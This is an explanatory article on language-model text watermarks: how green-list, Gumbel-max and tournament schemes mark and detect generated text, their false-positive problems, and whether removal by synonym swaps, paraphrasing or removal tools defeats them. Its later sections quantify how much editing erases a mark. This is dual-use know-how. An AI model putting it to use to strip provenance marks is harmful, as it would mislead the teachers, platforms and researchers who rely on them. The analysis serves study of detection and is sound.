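# Benign and adversarial uses of language-model watermarks: tracing generated text and filtering it from training data

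## What is a text watermark and how is it detected?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words a language model chooses at points where several would have worked. Readers do not notice the pattern, and it adds no labels or hidden characters to the text. A detector uses a secret number, called the key, to score a passage for the pattern. The score shows how unlikely such a pattern would be in text written without the key.

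*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for watermarking generated text. People can use such text for propaganda, fake news and cheating on coursework. It also accumulates on the web, where developers collect training data for new models, and they need a way to find and exclude it.

Watermarks differ from three other means of recognizing generated text. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed note attached to a file, and it doesn't carry over when someone copies the text out of the file. A stored log is the developer's record of everything its model has written, which the developer can search for a match. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) points out that this requires keeping every user's conversations. A style-based detector is a classifier that needs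 no key and guesses from patterns common in generated text, such as the frequent use of "quietly" mentioned in Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

### Tokens, probabilities and the key

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 of them or more. To write the next token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

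p(k) = exp(l(k)) / Σ exp(l(i))

Here l(k) is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model only computes these probabilities. Separate software then draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A watermark either changes the probabilities just before the draw or controls the draw itself.

How much room there is for this depends on the sentence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey"; it will hardly be "sugary". Entropy measures the freedom that remains:

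H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of one half, the entropy is 1 bit. If the probabilities are 99 and 1 percent, it is 0.08 bits. If a single token has all the probability, the entropy is zero and the choice can't carry a pattern. Developers can make the probabilities more or less even with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random.

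A watermark needs random numbers that someone can reproduce later. They usually come from a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software hashes the key together with the last few tokens of the text to produce a seed, which fixes the random numbers for the next token. These numbers change from token to token, and nobody without the key can predict them. Someone who has the key can recover all of them by hashing the same tokens in the finished text, usually without access to the model.

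Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays just as it would with dice, but someone who knows pi and has a list of the moves can work out afterwards where they came from.

### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the seed to divide the vocabulary in two. For each new token, the software takes these steps:

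1. It hashes the preceding token, or the preceding few, to get a seed.
2. With the seed it picks a fraction γ (gamma) of the vocabulary at random as the "green list". The rest is the "red list".
3. It adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
4. It turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

The division changes at each position, so "grey" may be green after one word and red after another. Adding δ to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ. With δ = 2, which the paper uses in many of its experiments, the factor is about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" each start with a probability of 50 percent and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises to 88 percent.

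The watermark barely changes the probability of a nearly certain token. Suppose "Obama" has a probability of 99.9 percent after "Barack" and is red. Even if every alternative is green, the model still writes "Obama" 99.3 percent of the time. The paper begins with a cruder version that bans red tokens outright. That version is very easy to detect, but in this example it would stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

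The softer rule still changes the model's word probabilities, so *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) classifies the green list as a biased watermark. A larger δ makes the watermark stronger and shifts word choices further from those the model would make without it.

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts. A writer who knows nothing of the lists, whether a person or another model, lands on a green token a fraction γ of the time. A text of T tokens should then contain about γT green ones, with a variance of γ(1−γ)T. If the actual count is s, the test statistic is

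z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

which is the surplus of green tokens measured in standard deviations. Take a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25. Chance would give 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 90, then z = 40 / 6.1, about 6.5. The normal curve puts the probability of such a count in unmarked text at roughly 3 in 100 billion. The exact binomial formula, which Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, use in place of z, gives about 7 in 10 billion. The two differ by a factor of twenty, which matters little here but would matter to anyone quoting the figure in a dispute.

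Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a watermark when z is above 4, which should happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000. In one experiment, a small open model, OPT-1.3B, continued news articles for 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. A text needed about 128 green tokens to cross the threshold. The watermarked texts averaged almost 160, and the detector found 98.4 percent of them. With δ = 1, it found only 77 percent.

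The formula assumes that each token is an independent trial, and repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name forty times gains forty green tokens from one chance assignment. The proposed remedy is to count each repeated sequence only once.

### Replacing only the source of randomness

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, described a watermark he designed while on leave at OpenAI. It controls how each token is picked from the model's probabilities without changing the probabilities themselves.

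In the simplest case, several tokens are equally likely to come next. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each one a number between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the highest number. The choice looks random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can recompute the numbers for the tokens in a text and see that they are higher on average than expected by chance.

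When the probabilities are unequal, the pseudorandom numbers have to be weighted. Aaronson explained the general rule in an interview with Filan (2023). Token i has probability p_i and pseudorandom number r_i, and the software picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i). Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and gets the number 0.5, while "grey" has probability 0.399 and gets 0.9. Their weighted values are 0.32 and 0.77, so the software picks "grey". Even if "sugary", with probability 0.001, gets 0.95, its weighted value is 0.95^1000, which is practically zero.

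The rule preserves each token's probability p_i exactly. If r_i is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln(r_i)/p_i behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p_i. The token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i) has the shortest waiting time. Among independent events of this kind, the probability that a given event comes first is its rate divided by the total rate. Since the p_i add up to one, this probability is p_i.

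The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens in the text, where r is the number assigned to the token that was written. In unmarked text each term averages 1, so 200 tokens give a total near 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the model had two equally likely tokens at every step, the average term in marked text is 1.5 and the total is near 300, seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. If only one token was possible at every step, the average stays at 1 however long the text is.

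The method is called Gumbel-max sampling. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens gave OpenAI's prototype a reasonable signal. Because the key and the context fully determine each token, the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, mention this drawback among the reasons for later designs.

Dathathri and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, kept Aaronson's principle in their scheme, SynthID-Text, but choose the token by a knockout tournament. The seed comes from the key and the last four tokens. It assigns every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for the first round, another 0 or 1 for the second round, and so on. A tournament of two rounds needs four candidates. The software draws them from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can enter more than once. Suppose the four draws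 after "cold and" are "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "wet":

| Round | Match | Scores in that round | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | overcast against grey | 0 and 1 | grey |
| 1 | overcast against wet | 0 and 1 | wet |
| 2 | grey against wet | 1 and 0 | grey |

The model writes "grey". A coin toss decides any tied match. If the four preceding words had been different, the scores would have been different, and "overcast" might have won.

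Averaged over many seeds, a match between two candidates leaves each word's probability unchanged. Consider a word with probability p. Both candidates are that word with probability p², and then it always wins. Exactly one candidate is that word with probability 2p(1−p), and then it wins half the time, because its score is equally likely to be the higher or the lower. Its total chance of winning is therefore p² + p(1−p) = p. Matches between three or more candidates make the watermark stronger but change the model's probabilities. They are a separate setting for cases where detection matters more than quality.

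The detector recomputes each word's scores and averages them over all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text averages 0.5. In marked text, a first round between two equally likely words has an expected winning score of 0.625. Half the time both candidates are the same word and the expected score stays at 0.5. Otherwise, the winner scores 1 in three cases out of four. Published experiments generally use 30 rounds, so a 200-token passage yields 6,000 scores. If these are independent, their average in unmarked text has a standard deviation of about 0.0065, so even an average of 0.53 would stand out. Later rounds contribute less because each round uses up some of the available entropy.

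Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini models and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, borrows from both families. As Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe it, the key sorts the tokens into groups, much as the green list does, but the model's overall odds don't change. The scheme limits how much entropy the key can use up, so the choice of token stays partly, and truly, random.

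At temperature zero, the model doesn't pick tokens at random, so Gumbel-max and tournament sampling have no random draw to control. The green list still works because it changes the tokens' scores. When their model searched for a likely sequence instead of drawing at random, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected the watermark in 99.6 percent of its texts.

### False positives and missed texts

A detector flags a text as watermarked when its score exceeds a threshold, so it can flag unmarked texts or miss marked ones. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts it flags, and the detection rate is the share of marked texts it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at which it was measured. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for textGrain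 at a target false positive rate of 1 percent. On passages about psychology, the detector found about 80 percent of those with 200 tokens and 95 percent of those with 400.

A false positive rate of 1 percent means that a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked texts. Readers easily mistake this for the chance that a flagged text is unmarked, which also depends on how many texts carry the mark. Suppose the detector catches 80 percent of marked texts and checks 1,000 texts. If 100 are marked, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 9, so about one flag in ten is wrong. If only 10 are marked, it correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags about 10, so most of its flags are wrong.

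The stated rate may be too low. The calculations so far average over all the keys a company might have chosen, but the company picks one key and uses it on everything. Dao and colleagues give an example in which nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10 percent of it. The average rate is then 1 percent, but a company that chose the tenth key has ten times that rate.

They then measured how often this happens by testing 1,000 random keys on collections of 10,000 unmarked texts each, with a target false positive rate of 1 percent. For the green list and for Gumbel-max, around one key in ten had a rate above 1.5 percent on ordinary web text and on computer code. This happens because all writing shares common phrases, so a key that happens to color frequent word pairs green raises the score of nearly every text. Hashing four preceding tokens instead of one makes such keys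 rarer, though they still occur with repetitive text such as code. However, with a longer context, changing one word disturbs the test at several later positions.

A second problem with SynthID-Text is that its more powerful detector uses a learned scoring function. No formula gives the scores that unmarked text should get, so whoever runs the detector has to set its threshold on a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues set the threshold on web pages, and it worked as intended on other web pages of the same kind. On Python code, however, all 1,000 keys exceeded the false-positive limit, and the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples. Google has not published the details of the detector it runs, so outsiders can't tell whether that detector would do the same. The result is still a good reason to distrust a threshold set on one kind of text and applied to another.

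For schemes that do have a formula, the paper recommends a much stricter threshold. It runs the test at α²/4 to hold the overall risk to α, counting both the chance of a bad key and the chance of a false alarm under a good one. For a target of 1 percent, the threshold is 0.0025 percent. No key then had a false-alarm rate above 1.5 percent on any of the paper's collections. On texts of 1,000 tokens, the detection rate fell only from 99.8 to 99.3 percent for the green list and from 98.6 to 95.3 percent for Gumbel-max, but it fell more on short passages.

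### Short and exact text

A watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the number of tokens, T, while chance variation grows only with the square root of T. In the worked example, 45 percent of the tokens were green, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. At that rate, z is about 0.46 × √T. A passage of 25 tokens reaches a z of only 2.3, which is weak evidence of a watermark. It takes 75 tokens to reach 4, and 200 to reach 6.5.

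Entropy has an even larger effect. If half the tokens in a passage have only one plausible option, the surplus drops from 20 percentage points to 10, and the passage must be four times as long to reach the same z. With or without a watermark, the next token after "2 + 2 =" is almost certainly "4", and the only right continuation of "Principia" in Newton's title is "Mathematica". Most code is similarly constrained, although Anthropic notes that comments leave some room. In such places a person and a model would write the same thing, and no test on the words alone could tell them apart. According to Rijo, OpenAI observed this effect in substantially lower detection rates for mathematics than for psychology.

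Low entropy caused nearly all the misses in the experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The model had recited a passage it had nearly memorized from its training text, or had filled in a template such as the time stamps of a sports report. When they excluded the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy, the detector caught all the rest. Dathathri and colleagues observe that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy because they concentrate probability on fewer next tokens, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further, so better models may leave less room for a watermark of this kind.

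Light proofreading by a model leaves very little of a watermark to detect. If the model corrects 20 tokens in a human essay of 1,000, those tokens would add about four green tokens to the count at the rate in the worked example, while the count in an unmarked essay of that length varies by about 14 either way from chance alone. When a model translates a text, it chooses all the words, so the mark can run through the whole translation even if every idea in it belongs to a human author.

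## Why might a watermark that can be removed still be useful?

Anyone who rewrites a passage thoroughly enough can remove its watermark. Anthropic acknowledges that replacing every word of Claude's text removes the mark, though light editing probably leaves part of it in place. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) also expect sufficiently motivated people to remove watermarks, but they think watermarks can reliably track generated text as it spreads over the internet, provided nobody is trying to evade detection. Watermarks mean that "active effort is required to make the text undetectable", whereas most generated text was previously undetectable by default.

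Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. Removing a watermark takes effort.
2. Most people who copy or publish generated text have no reason to make that effort.
3. Most marked text therefore stays marked.
4. Some tasks require finding only most of the marked text.
5. For those tasks, a removable watermark is good enough.

The conclusion applies only to text that was originally watermarked, and ordinary editing can weaken a watermark unintentionally. The claim about people's reasons is the most open to doubt because it holds for only some uses of watermarks.

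In a benign use, the people handling the text mostly have no reason to remove the mark. A use is adversarial if the person being tested gains by removing or forging the mark, whatever the tester's intentions. A teacher who checks essays to protect honest students is making an adversarial use of the watermark, because a student who let a model write the essay would gain by removing it. A linguist who counts generated pages on the web is making a benign use, because her count doesn't threaten the people who published them.

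### Accusing, measuring and filtering

The uses also differ in what an error costs and in how much text the tester has:

| | Accusing an individual | Measuring how far generated text has spread | Filtering a training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains by removing the mark | The person under suspicion | Hardly anyone, unless the results lead to labels or penalties | Few people, mainly those who want their text to influence future models |
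| Cost of a miss | One case goes unnoticed | The estimate comes out too low, which the analyst can partly correct | One more generated document stays in the corpus |
| Cost of a false alarm | Serious harm to an innocent person | The estimate comes out too high, which the analyst can also correct | The corpus loses one human document |
| Text available | Often a few hundred words | Thousands or millions of documents together | Millions of documents, but the filter has to judge each one separately |

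In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' classroom example, a false accusation is serious for the student, while a correct detection does very little for anyone's learning. An accuser therefore needs a very low false positive rate, which is hard to get from short texts. Cutting false alarms from one in 100 to one in 100,000 takes roughly three times as much text for the same detection rate, and the teacher can't make the essay longer. The students caught are also likely to be the careless ones, since those who set out to deceive have the most reason to remove the watermark.

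Even a correct detection may not support an accusation of cheating. Anthropic points out that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A student who only had Claude translate an essay would look the same as one who had Claude write it. A forged watermark could also incriminate someone who never used a model.

Measurement tolerates misses because an analyst can correct for them. Let p be the share of pages that came from a marked model, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of pages that the detector flags is then

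q = p·d + (1 − p)·f

which gives p = (q − f) / (d − f). Suppose d is 60 percent, f is 1 percent, and the detector flags 6.9 percent of a large sample. Then p is 5.9 / 59, or 10 percent. The analyst doesn't know which flags are wrong and doesn't need to.

The correction works only if d accounts for pages from which someone removed the watermark, and a laboratory test can't measure how often that happens. If removal has cut d to 40 percent, the detector flags 4.9 percent of the pages and the analyst estimates 6.6 percent instead of the true 10 percent. As long as people remove watermarks at a constant rate, the estimate still follows the trend, doubling when the true share doubles. A sudden increase in removal, though, would look like a fall in the amount of generated text.

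Filtering generated text from training data goes back to a 2011 watermark for machine translations as an aim. Used this way, the same detector would remove six in ten of the marked pages and one in a hundred of the unmarked ones. A developer with plenty of human text can spare the unmarked pages. Whether the remaining four in ten marked pages matter depends on how much generated text harms the model.

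Errors are also tolerable in some adversarial uses. Spammers have a reason to remove watermarks, but a platform that wrongly hides a post does less harm than a school that wrongly expels a student. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that social media platforms might use watermarks, along with other signals, to combat spam and fake news, and might explain the system's limits in their terms of service.

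### The impossibility result

A better design might seem to be the way to make watermarks safe for adversarial uses too. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, gave a mostly negative answer. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the text. A weak watermark withstands only certain specified changes, and at the least it survives copying and pasting. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

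- The attacker can judge how well a text answers the original prompt, at least up to the standard of the model's own answers.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them can reach the whole range of good answers.

An efficient attacker can then turn a watermarked answer into one that is at least as good and, with high probability, has no watermark. The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which watermarking scheme the model uses.

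The proof works because a detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small part of the good answers to a prompt. Someone who can move freely among the good answers will nearly always end up outside that part. Having many good answers to choose from therefore makes it possible both to add a watermark and to remove it, and neither is possible when a prompt has only one good answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three published schemes, using text from a small open model, and removed all three watermarks. For the green list, the average z on news articles fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual threshold of 4. GPT-4 rated the originals only slightly better than the new texts. They also predict that the assumptions will become easier for attackers to meet over time, because more capable models are better at judging quality.

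A removable watermark can still be useful if most people don't bother to remove it. The theorem doesn't address this, because it is about what an attacker can do, and no proof can settle what most people will bother to do. Zhang and colleagues write that weak watermarks can still help to keep generated text out of training data and to trace exact copies. They add that such watermarks make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, though a determined attacker will get past them.

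The attacker in the theorem also has an easier task than many real editors, because the new text doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. That is enough for a student who only needs another essay that would get the same grade. But a company that wants to remove the watermark from a press release has to make the same announcement in other words, and the theorem doesn't directly address how hard that is.

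The result does mean that if detection starts to harm people and a benign use turns adversarial, a better watermark can't restore that use as long as the two assumptions hold.

### Is removal trivial?

Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has required companies to mark generated text so that machines can recognize it. A month earlier, the software engineer Goedecke (2026) argued in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that this wouldn't work. A designer can hide a pattern in the visual noise of a digital image, but text has almost no comparable noise, so the mark has to be in the choice of words, and rewording destroys it.

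Goedecke thinks the EU's rules make text watermarks easier to remove. He expects the rules to lead to free public detectors, which would let people check whether their edits had removed a watermark. The rules also ask for marks that work across companies where technically feasible. He thinks companies would then have to publish their methods, and that text watermarks depend on keeping those methods obscure.

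The point about obscurity is the weakest part of the case, because the green list and SynthID-Text are both published methods and only the key is secret. The point about public detectors is much stronger, because people trying to remove a mark can also query a detector that is open to everyone. OpenAI has so far avoided this. According to Rijo, it gives access only to approved researchers and expert organizations, case by case, although its stated reason is the risk of missed marks and false positives.

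The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that an editor trying to remove a watermark can't see which words carry it and so has to change many of them, which may make the text worse. Software can do the work faster, and developers began to offer removal tools within days of Anthropic's announcement in August 2026. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the most popular one came from the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer, who told Business Insider that the first version took him about five hours.

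It is much less clear that the early tools worked. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) described many of them as stripping metadata or hidden characters. Claude's text watermark uses neither, so those tools leave it intact. Meyer admitted at the time that his tool couldn't yet deal with the word choices. According to Stanciuc, a version available six days later tried to, with no guarantee of success. Anthropic had not released a detector, so nobody outside the company could check whether the tools removed the watermark.

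A tool that removes a watermark may add one of its own. IT之家's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a comment to Business Insider that a remover which regenerates text with AI might itself have to mark the result under EU law. The text would then still be marked, but only someone with the key to the new watermark could detect it.

Goedecke's objection is about whether people can remove a watermark, so it doesn't refute an argument about whether they want to. But the easier removal is, the less motive people need. Only people with a good deal at stake will spend an afternoon removing a watermark, while a vague unease is enough if it takes one click. If writing software removed watermarks by default, users wouldn't need a motive.

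### Publishers, press offices and rewriting tools

Many people fall somewhere between attackers and those who don't care about the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of communications teams that write their own press releases and use Claude to tidy, translate or format them. The releases could then carry a watermark, which a team may want to remove simply because it misrepresents who wrote the text. Meyer supports attribution but similarly objects that the watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing", since it can appear both when Claude writes a text and when it only helps to edit one.

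Publishers who depend on search traffic have a commercial reason to remove a watermark. Liu (2026), in *Anthropic AI watermarking*, explained the change to readers of Search Engine Land, a trade publication for people who try to get pages ranked highly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, relays a remark by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge that engagement with media drops significantly once people know it is AI-generated. Readers can't see a text watermark, so it will hurt a publisher only if a platform or search engine tests for it and labels or demotes the page. Until that happens, publishers would remove it mostly as a precaution.

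Such publishers matter more than their number suggests because they produce so much text. Suppose 990 people each publish 10 generated texts a month and 10 companies each publish 1,000. If only the companies remove their watermarks, 99 percent of publishers keep theirs, but about half of the texts are unmarked. The argument for benign uses requires most text to stay marked, which doesn't follow from most people being indifferent to watermarks.

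People who use rewriting tools can also weaken a watermark without thinking about it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe rewording for style or tone as part of everyday work with generated text. Someone who runs a draft through a second program to make it sound less stiff may remove much of the watermark.

Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, observes that Google has watermarked Gemini's output since 2024 with essentially no controversy, and that Gemini now has a billion users. This fits the claim that most people won't bother to remove a watermark, but it may also mean that few of them knew about it.

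Anthropic's announcement drew far more attention. On August 13, SC Media counted more than 4,500 stars, a rough measure of developers' interest, for a removal project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Dellinger (2026), in *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude's AI Text Watermark*, reported that Meyer's project had more than 15,000 stars on August 19 and that search interest in "AI watermark remover" had risen 60 percent in a week. Starring a project takes only one click, and the percentage rise is hard to interpret without the starting level. These figures don't measure how much text lost its watermark, but they show that people can quickly stop being indifferent to a watermark once they hear about it.

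### How punishment could weaken the benign uses

Much of the alarm in August was about being found out for using AI. Dellinger describes people who use AI at work and don't want others to know, and expects many readers to treat a mark as proof that Claude produced the whole text. Mike Masnick has no sympathy for people who want to cheat, but in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) he predicts that critics of AI will use watermarks to attack people who use it reasonably, for instance to review and edit their own writing.

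Bergmann considers the fears misguided because the mark is invisible without the company's detector and careful revision can remove it. But the possibility of removal doesn't reassure anyone who wants watermarks to last.

The worry that watermarks will drive users to unmarked models is older than the current watermarks. In April 2023, OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users about technology for detecting cheating, and 69 percent believed it would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a competitor didn't. Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes these figures from the Wall Street Journal and points out that a determined cheat could choose another company's unmarked model. Such switching reduces the share of generated text that carries a watermark, even if nobody removes one.

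We can infer from these reports that adversarial uses of watermarks could also spoil the benign ones, even though counting pages or filtering data doesn't threaten writers. If people lose grades, jobs or readers over a watermark, they have a reason to remove it before publishing. Removing it for an employer also removes it for a researcher, because both read the same text, and this unmarked version is the one that later reaches surveys of the web and training corpora.

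The size of the effect would depend on where the penalties fall. Few school essays end up on the public web, so strict classroom rules would do little direct damage to a training filter, though they would create demand for removal tools that others could use. Penalties in search rankings or publishing would do much more damage, because they would reach the people who put out the most text.

OpenAI's restrictions keep watermark detectors away from accusers for now, which reduces the danger. The restrictions may not last, because OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes views on the responsible uses of text watermarks as still developing. They also don't stop people from rewriting text to avoid other detectors. Dellinger notes that people already use style-based detectors such as Pangram to accuse each other of using AI. Someone who rewrites a text to get past Pangram may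 destroy the text's watermark without knowing about it.

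## How much of a watermark survives ordinary editing?

OpenAI's October 2026 tests of textGrain covered edited as well as unedited text, at a target false positive rate of 1 percent. Rijo reports the results for different lengths and subjects. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article for China Science Daily, adds those for texts in which synonyms replaced some of the words:

| Text | Editing | Detection rate |
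|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | None | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | None | About 95% |
| Mathematics | None | "Substantially lower" |
| 400 tokens | None | 92% |
| 400 tokens | Synonyms for 10% of words | 66% |
| 400 tokens | Synonyms for 25% of words | 17% |

The synonym test starts from 92 percent rather than 95, so it probably used a different set of passages. A 17 percent detection rate is nearly useless for judging a single document, but it is seventeen times the rate expected in unmarked text, so someone testing a million documents would easily see the difference.

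Cutting words weakens a watermark less than changing them. Cutting a text from 400 tokens to 200 lowers the detection rate by 15 percentage points, while replacing one word in ten lowers it by 26. An editor who cuts a watermarked article in half may therefore leave it easier to detect than one who keeps its length but changes some of the words.

Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's textGrain technical report, told 樊 that the watermark mainly works against people who copy and paste generated text unchanged. He expects it to do little against careful rewording.

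### Scattered and concentrated changes

Automatic synonym replacement is a crude imitation of editing because it makes changes no human editor would make. *RMCW* (2026), which presents a different watermark, applies it to a news story about American air strikes in Iraq, with a substitution rate of one half. The software replaced "at" with "atomic number 85" because At is the chemical symbol for astatine.

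For the watermark, it matters more that such software scatters its changes through the whole text, whereas people often rewrite one paragraph and leave the next alone. Each change also spoils the test at the next few positions, because their random numbers depend on the changed token. If the hash covers four preceding tokens, a position still counts only when five tokens in a row are intact. With a quarter of the tokens changed at random, that holds for 0.75⁵, or 24 percent, of positions. The same calculation for other cases gives these shares of usable positions:

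| Tokens replaced | Scattered, hash of one preceding token | Scattered, hash of four | All in one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 59% | About 90% |
| 25% | 56% | 24% | About 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | About 50% |

机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026) explains that TextGrain also uses a window of preceding text. OpenAI's results fit this pattern. If the scores of marked texts follow a bell curve as wide as that of unmarked texts, detection rates of 92, 66 and 17 percent correspond to average scores 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. By this measure, replacing a tenth of the words removed about a quarter of the signal, and replacing a quarter of them removed nearly two thirds.

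On the same assumption, rewriting one solid block of 100 tokens in a 400-token text would leave a detection rate of nearly 70 percent instead of 17 percent. These estimates are rough. Under that assumption, the detector should also find 68 percent of the 200-token psychology passages, but OpenAI reports about 80 percent.

Light correction by hand does almost no damage to the watermark in a long text. Changing five words in 1,000 tokens disturbs about 25 positions under a four-token hash. Adding or deleting a word does no more damage than replacing one, because the random numbers depend on the neighboring tokens, not on their position in the text. Editing for tone does more damage because it changes nearly every sentence.

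A designer can reduce the damage by hashing fewer tokens, but this makes the pattern easier to work out from many samples and bad keys more common. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a compromise called SelfHash, which checks several tokens but takes its seed from only one of them, so changes to the others often leave the seed unchanged.

### Rewriting by machines and by people

In their 2023 reliability study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues simulated a much harsher treatment of watermarked text, deliberate removal. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model continued passages of web text under the green-list scheme, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, then each paraphrased the full results. The researchers tried several prompts for GPT-3.5, including some that told it not to reuse any pair of adjacent words, and kept the one that worked best.

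A detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen marked text higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Before paraphrasing, the AUC was above 0.999. Afterwards it stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that had started at 600.

These figures are less impressive when false positives must be rare. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 finds only about 20 percent of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and one with an AUC of 0.9 finds about 30 percent. The paraphrased texts of 2023 may therefore have been nearly as hard to detect as OpenAI's texts with a quarter of the words replaced.

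Part of the loss came from shortening. GPT-3.5 often summarized long passages instead of paraphrasing them, and reduced texts of 600 tokens to about 300, while Dipper reduced them to about 500.

A chatbot that only polishes a draft will probably keep more of the original phrases than one told to avoid them, but the 2023 experiments don't measure how many more.

The study also asked volunteers to remove the watermark by rewriting answers that another model, Vicuna, had given to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The researchers could usually still detect the watermark at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but they needed about 800 tokens, or 600 words, on average. They describe people as relatively strong attackers.

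Someone editing the same texts without trying to remove the watermark would presumably leave more of it in place, so 800 tokens is a pessimistic figure for incidental editing. The figure may be too optimistic for today's products, because the experiment used a small model and a watermark that raises the probability of green tokens. TextGrain limits how much the key can influence each token choice, and newer models tend to leave less entropy for it to use.

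### How much text makes up for the damage?

The 2023 study's main argument is that editing weakens a watermark without erasing it, and that a longer text can make up for the loss. Suppose that after editing, the share of green tokens is γ(1 + ε) instead of the γ expected by chance. In T tokens the surplus is then γTε. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the expected score:

z = γTε / √(γ(1−γ)T) = ε√(γT / (1−γ))

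Solving for T gives the length at which the expected score reaches a chosen threshold:

T = z²(1−γ) / (ε²γ)

With a threshold of z = 4 and γ = 0.25, this is simply 48/ε²:

| Green tokens after editing | ε | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.8 | 75 |
| 37.5% | 0.5 | 192 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 1,200 |
| 27.5% | 0.1 | 4,800 |

At these lengths the average score just reaches the threshold, so the detector finds about half of the texts. Detecting 95 percent of them takes roughly twice as many tokens.

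The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the watermark the volunteers left in the text. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a z of about 4.3. Reaching that z at 800 tokens requires an ε of about 0.26, which means that 31.5 percent of the tokens were green, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

TextGrain's signal also grows faster with length than chance variation does, although TextGrain doesn't use green lists. If replacing a quarter of the words leaves 37 percent of the signal, the text must be about seven times as long to compensate. By that estimate, OpenAI's detector would need about 3,000 tokens instead of 400 to return to a 92 percent detection rate. Few emails or product reviews are that long, though many reports are.

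If ε is zero, the watermark can't be detected in text of any length. This happens when someone reads a generated answer and then explains it in their own words without looking back at it, leaving none of the original runs of tokens for the detector to test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues expect most paraphrases to preserve some of these runs, because people and models reuse phrases and long words, which often consist of several tokens.

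Long words probably help less than phrases do, because the tokens after the first have little entropy.

Many texts are also too short. A post of 50 tokens needs about 49 percent green tokens to reach a z of 4, more than the unedited passage in the earlier example had. An analyst can sometimes solve this problem by testing all the pages of a website together.

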